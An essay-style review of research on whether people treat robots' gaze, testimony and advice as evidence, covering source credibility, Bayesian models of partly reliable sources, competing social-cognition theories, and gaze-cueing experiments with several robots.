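# Do people treat robots as informative? How people weigh signals, testimony and advice from artificial sources

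## What it means for a signal or a speaker to be informative

People learn much from each other without checking it. They believe what someone tells them, adopt a colleague's answer, or look up because a stranger is looking up. Robots now also turn their heads, point, name objects and recommend answers. Research on whether people treat robots as informative examines whether and when people use such behaviour as evidence about the world. It draws on human-robot interaction and on older work in psychology, philosophy and communication about whom people believe. Here, "informant" means any person or machine from which someone could learn about the world.

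Suppose a prize is in one of two closed boxes. A robot between them turns its head to the left. A person who wants the prize must decide whether the turn is any evidence of which box holds the prize.

What the person should conclude depends on how the robot works. The turn is informative if it is more likely when the prize is on the left than when it is on the right. Suppose the robot turns left 80 times out of 100 when the prize is in the left box, but only 20 times out of 100 when it is in the right. A left turn should then make the person more confident that the prize is on the left. If a random number generator controls the neck, the two figures are equal and the person should ignore the movement, however lifelike it looks. A robot that nearly always turns to the wrong box is also informative to someone who has noticed the pattern. Its reliability, meaning the share of cases in which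 its signal is correct, is close to zero, so that person should choose the other box. Formal models of belief in a source turn this comparison into a rule for how much a belief should change.

### Four responses to one head turn

How people respond is a separate matter, and "following the robot" can mean at least four things. A person's attention may shift to the left, perhaps before they think about the prize. They may infer what the robot "means", for example that it has detected something in the left box. They may come to believe that the prize is there. And they may open the left box.

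Any of these can happen without the next. A sudden movement draws the eye whether or not it means anything. Someone may conclude that the robot is pointing out the left box but suspect that its programmer wants them to lose. Someone else may open the left box with no belief either way, because they had to pick one or because the experimenter was watching and ignoring the robot seemed rude.

Research on persuasion made a similar distinction long before social robots. Janis and Hovland (1959), in *An Overview of Persuasibility Research*, separated attention to a message, comprehension of it and acceptance of it. They also distinguished real changes of opinion from "surface conformity", where a person pretends to adopt a view. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, make the point philosophically. A communicator wants the audience to understand and to think or act accordingly,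 but may achieve only the first.

The meaning of a look often has to be inferred, though this is easy to overlook because the meaning seems obvious. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), people taught a sorting task to a PR2, a large research robot, whose designers meant its gaze to show what it currently believed about the sorting rule. A teacher could read the gaze that way, but could also think the robot was watching where the object came from, or acknowledging the lesson, since a look at the bin in front of it resembles a nod. The gaze informs the teacher about what the robot has learnt only if the teacher reads it as intended.

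### Cues, signals and programmed gaze

Whether a look "means" anything depends partly on why it happened. A cue is anything that carries information to someone able to pick it up, while a signal is behaviour produced to convey information. *The Indexical Voice* describes this as the difference between information that is "given off" and information that is "given". Smoke is normally a cue to fire, but it is a signal when somebody lights the fire to warn the neighbours.

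Biologists use a stricter definition that doesn't refer to meaning. *The evolution of communication* (Scott-Phillips) counts an action as a signal only if it causes a reaction, the action has the function of causing that reaction, and the reaction has the function of responding to that action. The action is a cue if only the reaction has such a function, and coercion if only the action does. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* (Smit, 2016) gives examples. A predator's height is a cue because other animals can react to it as an indication of danger, though it did not evolve to affect them. A push is not a signal, because nobody evolved to respond to it by moving. Bared teeth in dogs probably began as a cue that a bite was coming and became a threat signal as natural selection acted on both the display and the reaction.

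A sender doesn't have to intend anything to send a signal in this sense. *Key notions in the study of communication* (Sperber, 2015) gives the example of the Monarch butterfly, whose wing pattern warns birds that it is poisonous, although the butterfly's thoughts play no part in producing the pattern. A robot could therefore send such signals without having a mind.

Whether the robot's head turn counts as a signal depends on which part of the engineering one considers. Humanoid robots such as Nao and Pepper usually carry a camera in the head, as *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation* notes, so the robot may turn simply to get the box into view. The turn would then be a cue, much like an ordinary human glance. But engineers also design gaze for people to see. According to *Does a robot’s gaze aversion affect human gaze aversion?*, the main motive behind gaze control systems has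 been to reproduce in robots the functions that gaze has between people. A turn designed for that purpose seems to be a signal, but there may be no knowledge behind it. A human glance is decent evidence because people find things out with their eyes, whereas a robot can take its information from a ceiling camera and turn its head only for show, or have no information about the boxes at all.

The human response also fits the definition badly. People's readiness to follow a gaze presumably developed in response to living faces, long before robots existed. In a reply to Sperber under *Key notions in the study of communication*, Scott-Phillips classes a case as coercion when the reaction has a function, but that function is to respond to something else. Sperber would rather call such cases manipulation. A classic (if now disputed) example is the Viceroy butterfly, which deters birds by copying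 the pattern of the poisonous Monarch without being poisonous itself. By this reasoning, a scripted glance from a robot with no relevant information is closer to the Viceroy's pattern than to the Monarch's. The classification may change once people have learned how a particular robot behaves and are responding to that.

Roboticists have not settled the matter either. In *Towards a Typology of Meaningful Signals and Cues in Social Robotics* (2011), Hegel, Gieselmann and colleagues keep the distinction between signals and cues and base it on the engineer's purpose. Signals are what the engineer implements to alter the user's behaviour, while cues, such as motor noise or jerky movement, may inform the user whether or not anyone planned them. One of their examples of a signal is a robot's gaze, which can establish joint attention. They also call explicitly human-like gaze deceptive because it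 simulates a human being.

Patrick Holthaus, one of the co-authors, later took the opposite view. Holthaus, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Communicative Robot Signals*, argue that the split adds complexity without helping, since engineers create a robot's appearance and its behaviour over much the same period and for communicative purposes. They prefer to ask five things about any robot signal:

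- whether it imitates living creatures or is artificial;
- whether the designer intended it or it is a by-product;
- whether it refers to the surroundings or to the robot's own state;
- whether it is honest or deceptive;
- whether it is explicit or needs interpretation.

In one of their cases, a Fetch robot rotates on the spot to reset its navigation software. The movement is an honest by-product that concerns only the robot's own state. But an onlooker may take it for confusion or special care, or look around for whatever the robot seems to have noticed.

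Holthaus and colleagues judge a robot's honesty by the information it has, whether or not that information is correct. By this standard, a robot that turns to the empty box because of a faulty sensor is honest, even though it misleads the person who opens the box.

*Toward understanding social cues and signals in human–robot interaction* (Fiore, Wiltshire and colleagues, 2013) uses "signal" in yet another way. The robot displays social cues, and the signal is the human's interpretation of them. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) still uses that definition. For comparing experiments, it works best to define a social signal broadly, as behaviour such as gaze, pointing, nodding or facial expression that observers can read as conveying attention, intention or knowledge. This definition leaves open whether the robot has any knowledge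 to convey, as it does for the person in front of the boxes.

### What makes a source believable

If the robot says, "The prize is in the left box," the person can understand the sentence but still has to decide whether to believe it, and may have only the source to judge by.

Source credibility is how believable a source seems. In the early 1950s the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale divided it into expertise, which is how far people think the source is able to make correct statements, and trustworthiness, which is how confident they are that it intends to say what it thinks is correct. Some later researchers add goodwill, the impression that the source cares about the listener. All of these are perceptions, so a robot in a white coat may seem expert even if it is no more reliable than chance.

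In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) of the Yale group gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. An article on whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Since the text was the same, a difference in how far readers changed their opinions had to come from the attribution. Experiments that present the same advice as either a person's or a machine's use this method.

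Sperber and colleagues use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the mental mechanisms that guard listeners against misinformation from others. They consider vigilance the opposite of blind trust, but compatible with trust itself. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people feel at ease close to strangers partly because everyone pays some attention to where others are going. They suggest that an utterance sets off two processes at once. The listener works out what the claim would amount to if true, which takes tentative trust, and also checks for reasons to doubt the source or the content. They contrast this with a view they associate with the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, that people accept what they hear by default and examine it only when circumstances demand. Sperber and colleagues question how people would recognise those circumstances if they were not already vigilant.

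Sperber and colleagues argue that a reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent, and that both can vary with the topic and the audience. They regard dishonesty as a bigger worry than incompetence. They reason that other people are wrong about as often as we are, since each of us is one of the "other people" to everyone else, but that their interests often differ from ours.

That argument does not apply to machines. A robot is not one of "us", and it may be right far more or far less often than the person listening to it, so its competence is an open question, unlike a neighbour's. A scripted robot has no stake in the prize, but its manufacturer or the experimenter may have one, and then the listener has to judge their benevolence.

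### Minds, agency and the intentional stance

People may also ask what kind of thing is turning its head. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's term "intentional stance" refers to explaining and predicting something's behaviour by ascribing beliefs, desires and intentions to it. *I Am Looking for Your Mind* describes it as a strategy that people adopt spontaneously towards other humans. Someone who takes this stance towards the robot might think "it has seen the prize and wants me to find it". Someone who takes the design stance, which is based on what a thing was built to do, might think "it turns to whichever box trips its sensor". The physical stance would explain the movement by the voltages in the neck motor, but few people would use it here.

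People can take the intentional stance toward a robot without claiming that it has a mind. *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* points out that they may merely treat robots as if they had mental states, and may change stance whenever another explanation works better. *The Intentional Stance Test-2* treats anthropomorphism as a broader notion that covers attributing any human characteristic, even seeing faces in clouds. "Mind perception" is the general term for ascribing mental capacities to something, including the capacity to feel. The part of it that matters most here is perceived agency, which is how far people take a source to think, choose and act on its own.

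People can learn something from a robot without framing its actions in terms of goals and desires, though *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* proposes that this framing might be crucial for interaction to go well. People rely on thermometers without crediting them with opinions, and a person who thinks only about the robot's sensor has a good reason to open the left box.

Perceived agency could still make people more or less likely to follow a robot's glance. It affects whether they see communicative intent, the aim of conveying something to an observer, or think the robot is looking for its own purposes. In both cases they need to ask whether the robot can detect prizes, but if it is trying to show them something, they should also ask whether it, or its programmer, wants them to get the right answer. An apparent mind may therefore lead people to give more weight to the glance of a robot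 that has no information, or it may make them suspect a trick. Track record, apparent agency and apparent expertise are separate grounds for following a robot, and if an experiment varies them together, researchers cannot tell which one people used.

### Three standard tasks

In a gaze-cueing task, a face or a robot looks to one side, a target appears on the same side or the other, and the participant responds to it as fast as possible. The gaze-cueing effect is how much longer participants take to respond when the target appears on the opposite side from the gaze than when it appears on the same side. *Gaze Cueing and the Role of Presence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Friebe, Malinovská and colleagues, 2022) used this standard comparison. Experimenters often have the gaze match the target on only half the trials, so that it doesn't predict where the target will appear. An effect under those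 conditions is evidence that the gaze shifted participants' attention, but not that they believed the robot.

Selective trust means accepting claims from some informants and not others. The selective-trust task comes from research on children. In the first part, the accuracy phase, one informant names familiar things correctly and another gets them wrong, such as by calling a ball a shoe. Both then give different names for an object the child has never seen. The experimenter asks the child what the object is called, and sometimes which informant the child would like to ask. The child's best guide is the informants' past accuracy. When one informant is a robot, the task can test whether children trust an accurate robot over an inaccurate human. A child may choose the accurate informant for some other reason, such as liking it better, so the design of the accuracy phase matters.

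Studies of adults more often use the advice task. The participant estimates something, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, then sees advice from a human or a machine and gives a revised estimate. The first estimate lets researchers separate the influence of the advice from agreement that was already there. The usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far the participant moved towards the advice as a fraction of the distance between the first estimate and the advice. It measures reliance, or how far people's answers or actions follow the source.

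### Why ratings of trust and reliance come apart

Asking people how much they trust a robot is much quicker, and many studies do this. The scale in *Source Credibility Measures*, which the communication researchers James McCroskey and Jason Teven published in 1999, has raters place a source on seven-point scales between 18 pairs of opposed adjectives, such as "phony" and "genuine" or "insensitive" and "sensitive". Six pairs concern competence, six goodwill and six trustworthiness. Some of these questions have no obvious answer when the source is a robot, and a warm overall impression can raise the total even though it has no bearing on whether the robot has accurate information about where the prize is.

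Even a sensible rating of a robot can differ from how people behave, because ratings tend to be about the source in general, while reliance concerns one answer on one topic. Someone who already knows where a prize is will not need the robot, however highly they rate it, while someone with no idea may follow a robot they consider mediocre because a mediocre hint is better than a guess. Behaviour also depends on how serious an error would be and on who is present, since people may comply out of politeness, which looks like reliance. In gaze cueing, people may respond to a robot's gaze without having any opinion about its trustworthiness to report.

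Hovland and Weiss measured trust, learning and opinion separately. Their students rated the trustworthiness of a long list of sources five days before reading the articles. After reading, the students took a quiz on the facts and answered separate questions about their opinions, which did not mention who had written what. Many robot studies use only one of these measures. When that measure is a rating, researchers have to infer from it what people would do.

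Neither measure shows whether people are right to rely on the robot. To judge that, a researcher also needs to know how reliable the robot is. Calibration is the match between how much people rely on a source and how reliable it is. Reliance is poorly calibrated when people follow a robot that turns its head at random or ignore one that is nearly always correct.

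## What theories predict about believing a machine

Someone who knows how often a robot turns towards the prize can work out how strongly a head turn indicates where the prize is. Outside the laboratory, people rarely know how often a source is right, so they have to judge the claim and the source together, often from a single report.

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann devised a simple model of this problem. The model is Bayesian, meaning it represents beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002) applies it to scientific instruments that may not work, and their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) applies it to witnesses as well.

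### A source that may be guessing

In the model, the listener does not know whether the source has any grip on the facts. With probability r, it tracks the truth perfectly, affirming the claim if it is true and denying it if it is false. Otherwise it is guessing, and it affirms the claim with probability a whatever the facts are. This gives:

- P(report if the claim is true) = r + (1 − r)a
- P(report if the claim is false) = (1 − r)a

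The two probabilities differ by exactly r. If r is zero they are equal and the report is worthless.

Suppose the person in front of the two boxes thinks the prize is probably on the right, and gives the left box a probability of only 0.3. The robot says, "The prize is in the left box." Let r be 0.6 and a be 0.5. The robot would then say this with probability 0.8 if the prize were on the left and 0.2 if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the person's new belief in the left box should be:

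(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 0.63

A more doubtful person, who sets r at 0.2, gets probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and a new belief of 0.18 ÷ 0.46, or about 0.39. Both people should now be more confident about the left box, but only the less doubtful one should open it. An experimenter who recorded only the choice of box might wrongly conclude that the more doubtful person had ignored the robot.

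The report is also evidence about the robot. A robot that tracks the truth would say "left" only if the prize were there, which the person gave a probability of 0.3, whereas a guessing robot says "left" half the time. The probability that this robot tracks the truth, r, therefore falls from 0.6 to (0.3 × 0.6) ÷ 0.38, or about 0.47. The person should believe the claim more than before but trust the robot less. If the person had started with a probability of 0.7 for the left box, the same report would have raised r to about 0.68. In general, a report lowers r whenever the claim seemed less likely than a, the chance that a guessing robot would make it.

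If a second, independent robot with the same starting r also says "left", belief in the left box rises to about 0.87 and r for the first robot recovers to about 0.65. If the first robot repeats itself instead, the figures are 0.75 and 0.64. Bovens and Hartmann prove that a repeated report from one instrument always adds some support, but they assume that a broken instrument makes a new guess each time. A robot playing back a script will say the same thing however often someone asks, so its repetition should add no support.

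People seem to reason roughly like this. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, cite experiments with simple scenarios in which lay people revised both their belief in a claim and their trust in its source. They also distinguish two ways of estimating reliability. One is to compare past reports with known outcomes, as with pregnancy tests. Children in a selective-trust task can do this because they already know that a ball is not a shoe. The other is to compare reports with one's own uncertain beliefs, as the person with the boxes did. This is risky because, if the prize really was on the left, that person lost trust in the robot over a correct report. Merdes and colleagues simulated the Bovens–Hartmann model and a rival by the philosopher Erik Olsson, and concluded that neither solves the problem of learning from sources whose reliability one has to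 judge by one's own beliefs.

Olsson's model allows any degree of reliability, from always right to always wrong, so it can represent the robot that nearly always turns to the wrong box. Bovens and Hartmann's basic model can treat that robot only as a guesser. If a robot says "left", then "right", then "left" again about a prize that hasn't moved, it can't be a perfect truth-tracker, so in Bovens and Hartmann's model the probability that it is reliable, r, drops to zero. In Olsson's model it may still be a fairly good source that made a mistake, which seems closer to a real robot with a noisy sensor. The drawback of Olsson's model is that a listener who starts out distrustful enough will take everything the robot says as evidence for the opposite.

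### When to give up one's own answer

People often have their own answer before the robot offers one. Suppose the two boxes are equally likely to hold the prize, the person's unaided judgement is right 60% of the time, the robot is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Over 100 trials they would disagree about 44 times, and the robot would be right in about 32 of those cases. The person should therefore switch to the robot's answer when they disagree, since it has a 73% chance of being right.

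Someone whose own judgement is right 90% of the time would disagree with the same robot about 26 times in 100. The robot would be right in only 8 of those cases, so this person should not switch to the robot's answer.

Under these conditions, the best rule is to go with whoever is more accurate. Refusing a good robot's answer therefore does not necessarily show prejudice against machines, and an experimenter has to know how well participants do without help before calling their reliance too high or too low. People who overrate their own accuracy will also rely too little on a robot, even if they judge the robot correctly. It also matters whether the person's and the robot's errors are independent, because their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears if both rely on the same misleading clue.

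However, the model doesn't set the initial value of r. Someone meeting a robot for the first time has no track record to go on, and theories of how people respond to machines differ on what they use instead. Some imply that people respond before they have estimated anything.

### Social habit

The communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people automatically, and without noticing, treat computers and other media by the social rules they use with each other. This approach is called "computers as social actors". Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, describe an experiment in which Nass and two colleagues had a computer teach people facts in either a male or a female voice. Participants later said that the male-voiced computer knew more about technology than about romance, and that the female-voiced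 one knew more about romance than about technology. They had apparently used a stereotype about people to judge the computer's expertise, although its voice was no evidence of what information it had.

This theory is attractive because one assumption explains so much, including politeness, personal distance and stereotyping. Clark and Fischer object to the claim that people respond automatically. When a robot greeted people, 97% returned the greeting in a study of children and teenagers, 78% in the lobby of a Danish concert hall, and 40% in a laboratory study with a robotic wheelchair. An automatic response should not vary so much.

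In a commentary on Clark and Fischer's article, Reeves replies that people have both kinds of experience and switch between them. Some responses are fast and involuntary, like a pounding heart when a dinosaur appears on a cinema screen, while others are reflective. This makes the theory more plausible but less useful for predicting belief. A frightened cinemagoer does not believe the dinosaur is real, and someone who says "hello" back to a robot may still doubt the next thing it says.

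### A mind behind the signal

A different view is that people respond fully to a social signal only when they think a mind is behind it. Wykowska, Chaminade and Cheng (2016), in *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition*, give the example of pointing. Someone who sees another person point at an object infers that the person wants them to attend to it. They also review evidence that beliefs affect gaze cueing, the shift of attention towards where someone else is looking, which earlier researchers had regarded as a reflex. In one study, people's attention shifted only when they believed the gazer could see where the target might appear. In others, a robot's face shifted attention less than a human face did, which Wykowska and colleagues attribute to people seeing less of a mind in the robot. Later experiments tested this more directly by changing only who people thought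 was controlling the gaze, or how an experimenter described the robot's mind.

*Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* argues more broadly that people process social signals more efficiently once they assume a mind behind them. Part of the evidence comes from economic games in which people cooperated less readily when they believed their partner was a computer rather than a human, and did not punish the computer. But those games are about strategy, and a player can distrust an opponent's motives without doubting its information.

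Seeing something is separable from having a mind, even though the theory fits the common-sense view that a human glance is worth following because somebody has seen something. A person who knows that a robot's camera has a cap over the lens should disregard where it points, whatever they believe about the robot's mind. The finding about what the gazer could see therefore fits the partly reliable source just as well. A mind also doesn't guarantee information. If a hidden operator steers the robot without having seen inside the boxes, a real mind is behind the head turn, but r is still zero.

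Measuring whether people assume a robot has a mind is also a problem. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* describes a study of robotic trash cans that rolled towards litter, then twisted and bowed. Children often put the litter in, and the researchers concluded that the children had attributed intentions to the cans. If responding correctly to a signal counts as proof that someone has assumed a mind, no experiment could show that a signal works without that assumption.

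### Reading the robot like an instrument

People might instead read a robot as they read a thermometer, judging it by whether it works and not by its face, voice or apparent feelings. Bovens and Hartmann discuss how scientists who are unsure of an instrument can repeat the measurement, look for theoretical support for its reliability, or calibrate it against something more reliable. Someone with a prize-finding robot could do much the same by asking it twice, learning how its sensor works, and opening a few boxes to check.

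People can treat a robot as informative without treating it as company. Clark and Fischer describe a study by Lee, Kiesler and Forlizzi in which visitors exchanged typed messages with a robot receptionist at the entrance to a university building. About half began with a greeting, and they were then more polite and made more small talk. The rest typed their question straight away, treating the robot more like an information kiosk. This difference doesn't imply that the brusque visitors believed the answers any less.

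The voice experiment is hard for this account to explain, because anyone reading a computer purely as an instrument should have ignored whether it sounded male or female. A talking robot also differs from a thermometer, which measures one thing, in that it may answer questions about almost anything. A good record at finding prizes is little evidence that it knows about medicine. The user has to guess how far the record extends, and an impression of expertise is likely to have the most influence on that guess.

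### Signals of teaching

The developmental psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely started from a different problem, which is how infants can learn from adults whose reliability they cannot check. According to their theory of natural pedagogy, human infants are innately prepared to be taught. Before showing an infant something, adults give "ostensive" signals, such as eye contact, sing-song speech, the baby's name, or a prompt response to what the baby does. Infants take these signals to mean that what follows is meant for them. They then look where the adult looks, and tend to treat what they learn as true of a whole kind of thing. For example, if an adult makes eye contact and then names a toy, the infant takes the name to apply to all toys of that sort.

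In terms of the Bayesian model, ostensive signals give r a high starting value. This default makes sense because a novice who waited for every teacher to build up a track record would learn very little. The theory extends easily to robots, because the signals do not require a human body. Goldman, Baumann and Poulin-Dubois, in their commentary on Clark and Fischer, cite studies in which infants were more likely to follow a robot's gaze if the robot behaved in a social and communicative way.

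But eye contact and sing-song speech also attract attention, so an infant may follow the robot's next movement just because they were already watching it, without expecting to learn anything. If the default does exist, a robot with no knowledge can trigger it as easily as a parent can. Adults should depend on it less, since they can ask how the robot got its information.

### Robots as depictions

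Clark and Fischer propose that people understand a social robot much as they understand a puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. In their main example, Honda's humanoid robot Asimo, they distinguish the machine made of metal and plastic, the machine seen as a likeness of a person, and the character it depicts, who can play football. People engage with the character while knowing that the robot is a machine, just as theatregoers are horrified when Hamlet kills Polonius but do not call an ambulance.

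This would explain how quickly people switch between treating a robot as a character and treating it as a machine. In one of Clark and Fischer's examples, a Danish woman returned a toast from a drinks-serving robot called Smooth, then spoke to her friends in Danish, which would have been rude in front of an English-speaking guest. It could also explain why people give puzzling answers about robots' minds. Of 90 children and teenagers who had spent 15 minutes with a robot called Robovie, 60% said that it had feelings and 89% said that a person could sell it. Clark and Fischer point out that "Robovie" can refer to the character or to the machine. A question such as "Does the robot know where the prize is?" is ambiguous in the same way, and people who say yes may only be describing the character.

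It is less obvious how people could learn facts from a character, since nobody relies on Hamlet for information about Denmark. The philosopher Johanna Seibt raises this difficulty in another commentary, arguing that a rescue robot can give orders as somebody's representative but not as Hamlet. Clark and Fischer reply that a character that shares our surroundings can do real things in them. For example, a robot concierge gave a shopper real directions when it said the bathroom was in aisle 13. They also think that people see most social robots as acting for "principals", the individuals or organisations on whose authority the robot operates. A shopper can play along with the concierge and still believe its directions because the shop presumably knows where its bathroom is. On this view, people should also expect a robot's knowledge to match its role, so they would expect a robot maths tutor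 to know maths but not history.

Petersen and Almor object in their commentary that people plead with cars that won't start, although a car doesn't depict anyone. They think a general habit of anthropomorphism explains how people treat both cars and social robots. Clark and Fischer answer that pleading with a car is one-sided, whereas a person and a social robot coordinate by communicating. Their answer is good for conversation but weaker for gaze, since a person can follow a head turn without coordinating with anybody.

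*The Dorian Gray Refutation*, also a commentary on the article, argues that the theory is not specific enough to test properly and that there are no data yet on how well it predicts. This seems right about belief. Clark and Fischer allow that some people play along and others don't, and that the same person may do both within a minute, so most results would fit the theory. The clearest test would probably be to change the principals. If people learn that a different organisation runs the robot, the theory predicts that their reliance will change even though the robot behaves as before.

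### Can a machine testify?

Philosophers disagree about whether a robot that says "the prize is on the left" is telling people something or only indicating it, as a gauge would. Billy Wheeler, in a paper summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), argues that some robots can give testimony because people can place epistemic trust in them, that is, trust them as sources of knowledge. Relying on a watch creates no social bond, even if the watch is reliable, but Wheeler holds that testimony involves one. As a result, a hearer can blame a speaker for a false statement, whereas nobody strictly blames a watch. On some philosophical views, the hearer also needs no further positive reason to believe the speaker.

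*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues from how people already treat AI systems. When a system gives the date of the Battle of Hastings, people may check it against other sources and adjust their trust to the subject, as they do with human testimony, but they do not dismiss the answer just because a machine gave it. When the system describes its own inner states, however, they refuse to treat the description as testimony at all.

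The argument about factual statements is not decisive, because a careful engineer also verifies, corroborates and adjusts for the subject when using a gauge. The behaviour is therefore consistent with treating a robot either as a source of testimony or as an instrument. A gauge, unlike a person giving testimony, has no responsibility for its readings, and it is doubtful whether present robots have any for their statements.

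Clark and Fischer's idea of principals offers a middle position. They suggest that if a robot tutor makes a mistake, the student may blame the tutor but hold the school or the robotics company responsible. On this view, the testimony is real but belongs to the company. This works well for a scripted robot, since somebody wrote the sentence, but less well for a robot that composes its own answers, because nobody at the company may ever have considered the claim, let alone vouched for it.

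This dispute matters less for deciding what to believe than one might expect. Merdes and colleagues note that the same formal models apply to instruments and to speakers. The two cases should differ in the starting value of r and in how people respond to a mistake. A person who hears testimony may begin with some trust and feel let down by an error, while a person who reads an instrument needs evidence that it works and will recalibrate if it fails.

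A robot may report a claim itself or only some evidence for it. Merdes and colleagues compare a doctor who says that a patient has a disease with one who says that a blood test showed a raised marker. In the second case, the patient has to consider how reliable the marker is as well as how reliable the doctor is. Bovens and Hartmann's original model includes this extra step. In their example, the prior, r and a are all 0.5, and the evidence is present with probability 0.75 if the claim is true and 0.25 if it is false. A positive report of the evidence raises belief in the claim to 0.625, whereas a direct report of the claim would raise it to 0.75. A robot's head turn could be either kind of report, since it could mean "the prize is there" or only "something moved there".

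### What each account predicts

Experimenters can test these accounts by changing the source's track record, who people think controls it, its body, or the subject it speaks about. The table gives the expected effect of each change on how far people follow the source. Several entries extend an account to cases it did not originally cover.

| Account | Track record changes | Supposed controller changes | Body changes | Subject matter changes |
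|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly reliable source (Bayesian standard) | Reliance follows accuracy | Matters only if the new controller seems better or worse informed, or more or less honest | Matters only as evidence of what the source can detect | Reliance follows expected accuracy on that subject |
| Social habit (Reeves and Nass) | Matters as it would for a person, though politeness may survive a poor record | Little effect, because the response is automatic | More human cues bring more reliance | Human stereotypes carry over, such as those about male and female voices |
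| A mind behind the signal | Affects considered belief more than the first shift of attention | Large effect: people follow more if they think a person is in control | Matters if it makes a mind seem more or less likely | Little effect, unless the subject is one the source could not have observed |
| Reading an instrument | Main basis of reliance | Little effect if accuracy stays the same | No effect, apart from visible sensors | Reliance stays within the subjects on which the source has proved itself |
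| Natural pedagogy (Csibra and Gergely) | Little effect on infants at first contact | No effect on infants, who respond to the signals | Human shape is unnecessary, but eye contact or prompt responses are needed | Stronger for general knowledge, such as names and uses, than for passing facts |
| Depiction (Clark and Fischer) | Changes what people think the character knows and how far they trust its makers | Large effect if the principals change | Changes what the character seems able to do | Reliance follows the robot's role, such as maths for a maths tutor |

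## Experiments on adults following a robot's gaze

If people respond fully to a glance only when they think a mind is behind it, they should follow a robot's gaze more when told that a person controls the robot's eyes, even if the eyes move exactly as before. Wiese, Wykowska and colleagues (2012), in *I See What You Mean*, tested this with the gaze-cueing task. They showed people photographs of a woman's face and of EDDIE, a robot head built at the Technical University of Munich. The eyes moved left or right, or stayed still, and then an F or a T appeared on one side of the screen. Participants pressed one of two keys to identify the letter. The eyes looked away from the letter as often as towards it, so their direction did not predict where it would appear.

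In the first experiment, the researchers told participants only that they would see a human or a robot. The gaze-cueing effect was 14 milliseconds for the human face and 5 milliseconds for the robot's. In the second experiment, the researchers used the same photographs but changed the description. One group read that a human controlled the robot's gaze, and the effect was 14 milliseconds for the human face and 15 for the robot's. Another group read that the human face belonged to a mannequin and that the robot was a robot, and the effect was only 4 milliseconds for each face.

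The faces' appearance cannot explain this, because both groups saw the same pictures. But the samples were small. The researchers analysed data from 23 people in the first experiment and 47 in the second, so the crucial comparison is between groups of 23 and 24. A third experiment, in which participants reported where the letter was instead of which letter it was, gave the same pattern.

Wiese and colleagues concluded that people's attention shifts a little to follow any pair of eyes, and shifts more when they believe there is a mind behind the eyes. But the description may have changed other beliefs too. A mannequin can't see, whereas a person steering a robot probably can, and usually has a reason for looking where they do. The participants may therefore have responded to a source that seemed better informed. If so, they did it out of habit, since neither face was informative in this task.

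### What the robot can see

Morillo-Mendez, Stower and colleagues (2023), in *Can the robot "see" what I see?*, varied what a robot could see without changing how they described the robot. Each participant sat facing a NAO robot that had a screen on either side. A NAO's eyes don't move, so it turned its whole head towards one screen. About a quarter of a second after the movement began, a letter appeared on that screen or the other one. In half the blocks of trials, barriers stood between the robot and the screens. The researchers had told all participants that the robot's gaze would not predict where the letter appeared.

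In the statistical model, the gaze-cueing effect among the 46 people analysed was about 17 milliseconds when the robot had a clear view and about 9 when the barriers blocked it. In a simpler comparison of medians, the effects were 13 and 9 milliseconds. The reduction was statistically significant, though not by much, and people still shifted their attention towards a screen the robot could not see.

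Morillo-Mendez and colleagues take the reduction as a sign that people attributed mental states to the robot. But people could have taken account of what the robot could see without attributing a mind to it, as they can with a camera. The barriers may also have interrupted the shift of attention directly, because they stood between the robot and the letter. An arrow pointing past the same barriers would have shown how much of the reduction depended on what the robot could see.

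The remaining effect is hard to explain if people follow only a gaze that seems informed. Experiments with human gazers have not settled the matter, since blocking the gazer's view removed the effect in some, weakened it in others and made no difference in the rest. Morillo-Mendez and colleagues discuss a theory that following a gaze is a learned routine that starts automatically. On this theory, knowing that the gazer can't see the target only partly suppresses the routine, and suppresses it least when the direction of the gaze is obvious.

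### Looks that fit the task

People usually look at things for a reason that an onlooker can guess. *Predictions and goals modulate use of partner's gaze during joint action* (Perez-Osorio, Wiese and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot with movable eyes. One tested whether people follow the robot's gaze more when the look makes sense.

Each participant stood across a table from iCub, with two transparent bottles between them. A recorded voice mentioned something to drink, something to do the laundry, or the nice weather. A projector then coloured the bottles so one stood for orange juice and the other for fabric softener. iCub turned its head and eyes to one bottle, and a letter flashed for 300 milliseconds under one of the two. The robot's gaze did not predict which bottle the letter would appear under. After the participant identified the letter,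 the robot picked up a bottle and handed it over, and the participant judged whether it was the right one.

Among the 39 people analysed, the gaze-cueing effect was 41 milliseconds when iCub looked at the bottle that matched the sentence, and 22 milliseconds after the remark about the weather. When iCub looked at the wrong bottle, such as the softener after a request for a drink, the effect was minus 15 milliseconds, which the researchers did not consider a reliable effect. Eye tracking showed that participants mostly kept their eyes on the robot's face, as instructed, so their attention shifted largely without eye movements.

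Perez-Osorio and colleagues conclude that people use a partner's gaze only when it fits the shared goal. But adding two separate influences together would produce nearly the same figures. Suppose the request for a drink draws attention to the juice, with an effect of 28 milliseconds, and the robot's gaze has a constant effect of 13. The total is 41 when they agree and minus 15 when they conflict. On this reading, the gaze still has its full effect when it conflicts with the goal, but the goal's effect is larger.

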